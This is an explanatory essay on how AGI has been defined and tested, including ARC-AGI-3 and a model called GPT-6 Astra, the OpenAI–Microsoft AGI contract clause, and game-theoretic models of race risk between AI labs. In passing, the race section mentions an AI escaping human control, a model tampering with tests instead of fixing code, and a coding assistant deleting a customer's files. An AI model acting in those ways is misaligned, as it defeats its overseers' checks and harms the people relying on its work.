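The term 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of each environment. It halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong.

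Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it would collect a large reward only in chess, a fairly complex environment that therefore has a tiny weight. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it could learn something in many simple environments.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure of *K*, one would have to know what every shorter program does, but some run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter proposed in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that a practical test might use a measure of complexity that also accounts for a program's running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops an approximation because the original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

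An approximation would still have two problems. First, the weights depend on the reference computer, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that a suitable choice of computer can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment. Second, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet together they barely affect the score. Most of what people would want an AGI to do, such as running a company or nursing a patient, is presumably far more complex than that. The formula shows that general intelligence can be defined precisely without mentioning people, but it gives little help in deciding whether a particular machine has it.

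### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet also considers a wide range of tasks, but he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. On this view, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge.

His best example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. A person at that level would have adapted to a new character fairly quickly.

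*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) reasonably objects that the everyday idea of intelligence seems too "sprawling" to reduce to efficient learning, even though efficient learning is clearly a sign of intelligence. An elderly judge may learn new software slowly and still have excellent judgment about the law. An AI with the judge's knowledge and pace of learning might be very useful to a court, but it would do poorly on Chollet's measure.

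The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, turns his view into tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The foundation's first two tests used static puzzles made of coloured grids. The foundation believes developers' models improved at these partly by practising on similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code.

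ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players need only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. Only 25 of the games are public. Most models are tested on a private set of 55, which are harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

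If a typical successful human needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped to limit the effect of lucky shortcuts. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a full score is well above what an average person would get.

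### GPT-6 Astra and the effect of memory

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models in its title. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises it when it gets too long. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the "high" setting, the model scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively.

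OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The harness used at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. As the record grew, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

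The model had not changed, so the low scores had partly measured the test's setup. The higher Astra score seems fairer for a comparison with people, because human players remembered their thinking from one move to the next and were not limited to their notes. The standard harness has the advantage of testing every company's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher one, and advertises 99.9% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

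Some kinds of help would make the comparison unfair. Researchers at Duke University used a few of the public games to build a harness for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The harness raised the model's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score on another game stayed at zero. The researchers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit some games, so the improvement partly reflected their own intelligence. Letting a model keep its own reasoning adds no such strategy.

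Retained reasoning also doesn't give a model the long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, because it lasts only for the length of a game. They wanted to know whether a model could learn something on Monday and use it the following week. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn quickly within a session, but provides little evidence about whether it can accumulate experience as an employee does.

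In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* stated, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A test can rule out AGI without being able to confirm it, so ARC Prize was not necessarily changing its standard when it said in September that a full score is not proof of AGI either. ARC Prize also says it gave this warning when it launched the test.

Its reason is that the games are small and closed. Their rules never vary at random, each has a fixed goal, and most people who finish one do so in minutes. The foundation's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, including running a classroom or speaking Korean. The score also measures only one kind of efficiency and leaves out cost. Astra's run at 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

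Still, the result refuted ARC Prize's prediction that models would keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. With its reasoning kept, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. People who argued in March that language models could not be AGI because they learned new tasks too inefficiently now need a better argument, or at least a broader test.

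The case that AGI has arrived also now depends on the definition used. Aguilera Briones wrote that the performance, psychometric and learning approaches measure three different quantities, rather than giving "three estimates of one quantity". On evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that neither the psychometric nor the learning approach supported the claim that AGI had arrived. Astra has weakened that finding for the learning approach, but its game scores cannot substitute for tests of the ten abilities. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared public claims that Astra was AGI with the many tests researchers had proposed, and found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on several of them.

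### Is human intelligence general?

All these definitions except Legg and Hutter's use humans as the example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because humans are specialists. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects, and these abilities feel simple only because people are so good at them. People do badly at tasks outside that range. They cannot navigate by echo as bats do, and Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is weak compared with ordinary chess software.

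Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. They said the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their argument is stronger, because a very basic computer with unlimited time and memory could also carry out any computation, and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason.

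"General" rarely means "unlimited". A general hospital does not treat animals, but it treats a much wider range of conditions than an eye clinic. Chollet concedes that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", and he measures it over the range of tasks that fit within human experience. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but people normally use the word "general" this way.

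Within that range, humans are also less specialised than the argument suggests. Chollet notes that people handle situations their ancestors never met during evolution. For example, people learned calculus and how to fly aircraft with much the same brains as ancestors who needed neither skill to survive. People also wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. The ability to build tools for tasks one is bad at is a kind of generality, and comparing humans and programs only at chess leaves it out.

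The argument is more persuasive as advice about goals. There may be little reason to copy human weaknesses, or to stop at the human level in tasks such as predicting how proteins fold. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any important human task and also do things humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks, an approach close to Chollet's. But someone would still have to decide which tasks are important, and that decision would depend on human interests as much as the definitions they reject do.

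## AGI in contracts and company announcements

For nearly seven years, the definition of AGI had commercial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Their contract gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI built AGI. If OpenAI decided that one of its models was AGI, Microsoft could lose its rights to the technology behind its main AI products.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

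When OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft began in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to OpenAI, which VentureBeat quoted in 2023, Microsoft had agreed to leave AGI itself to "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". OpenAI's six-member non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover anything that qualified.

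The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. The contract therefore has the same ambiguities, such as whether "most" refers to tasks or to wages, and it left OpenAI's board to settle them.

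Microsoft would have kept the older models, but Copilot, its AI assistant, would have been stuck with the last model from before the declaration while OpenAI sold newer ones. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, The Information reported, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The concession became more worrying as the models improved.

Accounts conflict on how much Microsoft still had at risk after it invested another $10 billion in 2023. The Information reported that Microsoft had access through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that AGI had arrived. But a source cited in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Musk's lawyer also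 told the court that the 2023 terms covered AGI. Microsoft later bargained hard over the AGI clause, which suggests that its executives still saw it as a risk.

### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Willison (2026) quotes the key passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the definition in OpenAI's charter, so a system would have had to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to generate those profits.

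A federal court order, *Elon Musk, et al., v. Samuel Altman, et al.* (2026), makes it fairly clear where the number came from. OpenAI had capped what each investor could earn. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on its 2021 investment and $60 billion on its 2023 investment, which comes to

$20 billion + $12 billion + $60 billion = $92 billion.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives the same figure from Microsoft's planning documents. Microsoft's entitlement thus made up nearly all of the reported threshold. If the reports are right, OpenAI could not invoke AGI against Microsoft until the company's systems could earn enough to pay Microsoft in full. Such a threshold is ordinary investor protection, unrelated to how intelligent a machine is.

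According to testimony that GeekWire reported, the entitlement was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in just under four years. If the AGI threshold rose with it, a model that narrowly met it one year could have fallen short the next.

Every definition in the previous two sections concerns what a system can do. Profit also depends on what customers will pay, what the system costs to run and what competitors charge. In an invented example, a company's system does an office task at a cost of $10, and the company charges $50 and sells 500 million tasks a year. Its profit is $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion in five years. If a rival builds an identical system and competition pushes the price down to $12, the company's profit at the same volume falls to $1 billion a year, and it needs 100 years to reach the same total, even though its system is just as capable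 as before.

A profit test can misclassify systems. A program that only chose which advertisements to show could count as AGI if it made enough money, while a system that could do every job in the world would not count if a charity gave it away.

A profit test is attractive because profit is easier to measure than intelligence. But the reported wording referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would have had to forecast them. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a forecast of $100 billion in profits would have been easy to dispute.

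### How the clause ended

In 2025, OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft's earlier investments effectively let it veto the change. The Decoder reported that Microsoft was withholding its approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. According to press reports summarised by OODA Loop, Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted anyone could reach it. Each side's opinion matched its financial interest, so neither opinion is good evidence about the technology.

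In 2023, Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that OpenAI and Microsoft could end up in a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its non-profit mission, because Microsoft's interest in profit could directly conflict with that mission.

OpenAI and Microsoft reached a compromise in October 2025. Until then, OpenAI's board could decide alone whether AGI had been achieved, and Microsoft feared a premature declaration, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's licence to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

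A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted through 2030. OpenAI still had a reason to declare AGI early, but it could no longer do so on its own. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the evidence they would require.

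Under the same agreement, Microsoft could now pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. These limits were more precise, since an auditor could check them against training records without a theory of intelligence.

Willison notes that as late as February 2026 the companies said their contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. On 27 April, they removed the AGI clause. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI would share revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The term AGI does not appear in the announcement, but Willison read that phrase as the end of the clause, and The Decoder reported that the clause was gone.

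The companies said they wanted simplicity, flexibility and certainty. This is believable, since a date is easier to plan around than a panel's verdict. They also had less reason to fight over the old terms. Microsoft's exclusivity had weakened because OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, with no cap on its returns, so it would profit from OpenAI's success both before and after AGI. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI, but gained a limit on the total, which The Information put at $38 billion.

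### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from a report in The New Stack.

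In a separate interview quoted by AGI Society, Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Four days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it.

Brockman's colleagues had been more cautious. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the launch, reports that about a week earlier Altman had said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, though he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Around the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. The commentary argues that AGI cannot have arrived, because people would stop arguing if it had, but people who agree about everything Astra can do may still disagree about what "AGI" means.

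Brockman and Huang both had something to gain, since OpenAI was promoting a new product and Nvidia sells the chips that such products run on, though both men may have been sincere. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have started a process with billions of dollars at stake, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to challenge the evidence. In September 2026, Brockman could use the term AGI without having to prove that it applied.

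### The experts' replies

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, did not believe the claim. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He is probably right, but how much such failures matter depends on the definition of AGI. A system could have a few of them and still outperform humans at *most* valuable work. They would count for more against the claim as Walsh described it, that the system matches *all* human mental abilities.

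Musser reports that two people who helped establish AGI as a research field also had doubts. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet, and should learn better than people do from much less reading. Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 does not resolve this objection, because the test does not measure how much material a model learned from beforehand. Ben Goertzel said that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first objection is odd, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be at the human level by most definitions. His point about creativity is more serious, but also harder to test.

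Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, argues that the first language models were already general, a view he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig set out in a 2023 essay. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. Musser notes that this is not true of people, since some patients lose their language to brain damage but can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. If he is right, Astra is AGI, but so were much weaker models, and its launch did not begin a new era.

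Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game and writing a legal brief without inventing any cases. According to AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

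The list is a good test of breadth because skill at one task gives little help with many of the others. It is also very demanding, since three of the ten tasks are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that managed the other seven would still need to do one of these to pass, so almost no human would pass. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a machine is less capable than an ordinary person, though passing would be impressive by nearly any standard.

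A company can also make one model look more general by crediting it with another model's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and that Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The discovery is evidence about OpenAI's research, but it cannot be credited to Astra.

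### Astra against the definitions

AGI Society found no generally accepted test for AGI. For two of the proposed tests it compared, the Turing test and the Lovelace test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace test by creating something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it.

The direct results are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Brockman had called Astra's control of a user's computer particularly important, but given the OSWorld score, a user would still have to check its work.

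The main families of definitions give the following verdicts.

| What the definition requires | Verdict on Astra | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended use of language | Met, as it was by earlier models | Little, because the standard is low |
| Most economically valuable work | Not met if physical jobs count fully; otherwise unproven | Most occupations outside software and research |
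| The level of a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Plausible but unproven | A representative set of tasks, with skilled adults for comparison |
| The full range of human mental abilities | No verdict | A complete profile, above all long-term memory |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Strong results in short games; unproven elsewhere | Skills that take people months or years to learn |

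Huang's unqualified statement is therefore true only under the least demanding definition. A flat denial would also go too far, because testers have not yet measured much of what the stricter definitions require. The largest gap in testing is in work and learning that last for weeks, which matter to almost any employer but are expensive to test.

### Whether to keep the term

Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term. In his view, nobody, including the two companies that wrote a definition into a contract, could ever agree on what it means, so OpenAI might as well use the word to sell a model. Altman recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the term and talks about "powerful AI" instead, according to 虎嗅网, though that phrase is no more precise.

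Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra by. She also asked why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence, since it leaves out care and ethical judgement. In 2023, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told VentureBeat that even debating who should declare AGI lent legitimacy to the idea that it was possible, and that OpenAI's focus on AGI ignored the effects of existing systems. Her first point is weaker now because the possibility of AGI is much harder to dismiss, but her second still has force, since a model can do harm without meeting any definition of AGI.

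One argument for keeping the term is that the law already uses many vague words. Courts routinely decide whether a driver took "reasonable care", although no statute lists every careless act. Casey considered it unusual for a board to rule on AGI but saw no legal obstacle, and noted that company law generally expects directors to oversee questions critical to the company's mission.

However, "reasonable care" is an imperfect comparison. Judges have applied that phrase to thousands of accidents, and each decision makes the next one more predictable. OpenAI would have declared AGI only once, so its panel would have had no earlier cases to follow. The board that originally held the power to declare AGI was also part of an organisation that stood to gain from the decision. An impartial panel with a published standard might have worked, but the companies dropped the clause before it was tested.

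A vague term like "AGI" is better suited to planning. A government can prepare for machines that can do most office work without knowing exactly when they will arrive. It can estimate how many jobs are already affected and decide what to do if the number doubles. People can use "AGI" to indicate roughly which future they are discussing, and turn to the graded scales proposed by Google DeepMind's researchers for more detail.

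Dropping the word would also make some promises harder to enforce. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, testified in May 2026 that this had not changed. If AGI is only a "spiritual concept", outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company has fulfilled that mission. They would do better to ask OpenAI what it means by AGI than to let it stop using the term.

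Contracts and laws that impose a duty at a particular moment need something more exact, such as a date, an amount of computing power or a score on a named test. All of these are crude, and tests can go out of date quickly. Suppose a law passed in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, had defined AGI as a score of 95% on that test. A model called Astra could have triggered the law that September, although the test's designers do not claim that Astra is AGI. Legislators who use such a threshold should expect to revise it often, and should say in the law who has the power to do so.

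## Why a race between firms could raise the risk of disaster

Companies can race toward AGI without agreeing on how to define it, as long as each expects to gain by staying ahead of the others. Many people in AI safety worry that this competition raises the risk of an extreme disaster, such as an AI escaping human control or helping someone build a deadly pathogen. Economists have begun to build mathematical models of how competition affects this risk.

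The argument has four premises.

1. The first firm to build AGI wins a large prize.
2. Taking precautions slows a firm down.
3. A disaster harms every firm, whichever one causes it.
4. Firms cannot bind one another to be careful.

If all four are true, each firm will probably take fewer precautions than it would if the firms decided together. But this doesn't show how likely a disaster would be without a race. If the chance were one in a billion, even a hundredfold increase would hardly matter.

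### The premises and their weak points

There are several reasons to expect moving early to benefit a firm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm with more users learns more about where its model fails and can use that information to improve the model. A lab with the best internal model can also use it to help build the next one. Customers who have taught an AI agent their habits are reluctant to start again with another company's agent.

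Still, being first may not bring dominance. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Anthropic launched Claude, yet the two companies' newest models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The research organisation RAND distinguishes a self-reinforcing lead, which grows until rivals can no longer catch up, from a temporary head start. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that even someone who built a well-aligned AGI first would still face dangers such as misuse and war, so the race is not winner-takes-all. But firms may hurry even if the winner doesn't take everything. A one-year head start could be worth tens of billions of dollars, and managers who wrongly believe the race is winner-takes-all will hurry as much as if they were right.

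The premise that safety work slows a company down is more doubtful, because some safety work makes a product better. A model that tampers with tests instead of fixing the code is both badly aligned and frustrating for paying customers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that demand for safety and security varies with the customer's incentives. A bank, for example, has more to lose from a leak than someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday. But customers reward only the safety they notice. They are unlikely to notice a month spent checking for a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe, and when a company uses a model only internally, there are no outside customers. The premise therefore seems true of precautions against rare disasters, though not of much everyday safety work.

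Many failures also hurt mainly the firm that causes them. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, its maker may lose the customer to a rival, so competition gives the maker a reason to be careful. An early release can even be useful if it reveals a fault while the damage is small. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and prevent further harm. That is reasonable for most software but not for a pathogen, which nobody can withdraw. The third premise holds only for disasters large enough to harm firms that did not cause them.

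*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". However, firms can sometimes cooperate without a contract. Rivals that deal with each other for years may hold back because each expects the others to retaliate if it does not, and a government can impose the same rule on all of them. Retaliation works less well if one firm might soon win so decisively that the others cannot respond.

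### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. It need not be good for any of the players. Suppose two labs each choose to be careful or hasty, and each lab's payoff is as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 3 | 0 |
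| **Lab is hasty** | 4 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each lab gets one point more by being hasty, whatever its rival does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both labs to be hasty and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

Now suppose haste is dangerous enough that a hasty lab with a careful rival gets 2 instead of 4. If both labs are careful, neither gains by switching to haste, so mutual care is an equilibrium. Mutual haste remains one too, because a lab that is careful alone still gets 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and what each lab does depends on what it expects the other to do. A promise to be careful would keep both labs careful if both believed it, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each lab would want to break it.

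People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma without checking the payoffs. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the label and sensibly lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom, since those estimates determine what kind of game it is. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that simple game-theoretic stories may contain some truth but often misread human psychology.

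### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which each team can choose any level of care, not just "careful" or "hasty". The model uses these symbols.

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the team's chosen level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
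- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival, from 0 to 1.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, where *s* is its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care whose AI works, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

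A team that abandons all precautions adds only one point to its score, so μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, abandoning all precautions makes up for only a tenth of the largest possible gap in ability.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so in equilibrium they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find that *s*, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

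The team benefits because its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the team gains *se* by winning instead of a rival. Its expected benefit is therefore about ε*se*/μ.

The loss arises when the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The probability that its AI fails is now higher by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

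In equilibrium the benefit and the cost must be equal:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least *en*, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team chooses total safety. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1/2 and the risk is 50%, while five teams each choose *s* = 1/5 and the risk is 80%. Lowering enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. Nobody knows the real values of μ and *e*, so these percentages are not forecasts.

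Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to hurt it, but skipping precautions improves its chances of winning by just as much as before. The teams would also prefer a safer race. In the 50% case, each has an expected payoff of 1/4, compared with 1/2 if both were completely safe.

Enmity between firms can have commercial causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, suggests that a firm may mind losing less if the first-mover advantage is weak, or may particularly dislike a disaster that would damage the wider economy. Owning shares in a rival should also lower a firm's enmity toward it. Google and Microsoft, for example, own shares in Anthropic and would profit somewhat from its success. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, since each would presumably still much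 rather win itself.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Suppose every team knows every capability. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level at least Δ lower than the leader's *s*. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

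When μ = 1, the average gap between two teams is one third, so with *e* = 1 the average risk is about 67%, up from 50% when the teams have no information. A team that doesn't know how close the race is has to choose its precautions for the average case, but a team that knows it is level with its rival will drop almost all of them.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve an intermediate case in which each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take large risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. Their formulas give the following risks for μ = 1.

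| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, though this makes little difference with five bitter rivals. When rivals are less hostile, teams that know only their own capability would be safer if they shared that information.

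Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and with more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak. With μ = 1, extra teams increase the risk in this version too.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams knew almost nothing about where they stood in the race, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Labs now publish benchmark scores and outsiders compare their models, so firms know much more about their position, though not about the models their rivals keep internal.

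However, the harm from information depends on the model's hard-to-defend assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a millionth. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, adds luck to a two-team version. Small leads then matter less, so teams gain less by cutting corners. Teams that learn they are far apart also feel less pressure to do so. Unless the higher score almost always wins, telling both teams each other's capabilities is often safer than letting each know only its own.

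Emery and colleagues also question the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a losing team's AI can cause one too, the race becomes more dangerous, partly because the teams that fall behind cut the most corners and partly because each team relies on the others' precautions. This scenario seems closer to the real industry, where companies that are not in the lead still train and release powerful models.

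### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms whose choices affect when AGI arrives, unlike the teams in the Armstrong model. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves the firm's chance of being first and makes AGI arrive sooner, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI will cause "doom" but delays AGI.

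If more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger share of them to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result for teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities, although the models differ in how firms gain speed.

Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. This sounds irrational, but an invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well and nothing to its rivals. Doom costs every firm 100 and has a 60% chance of following. The expected values for a firm are

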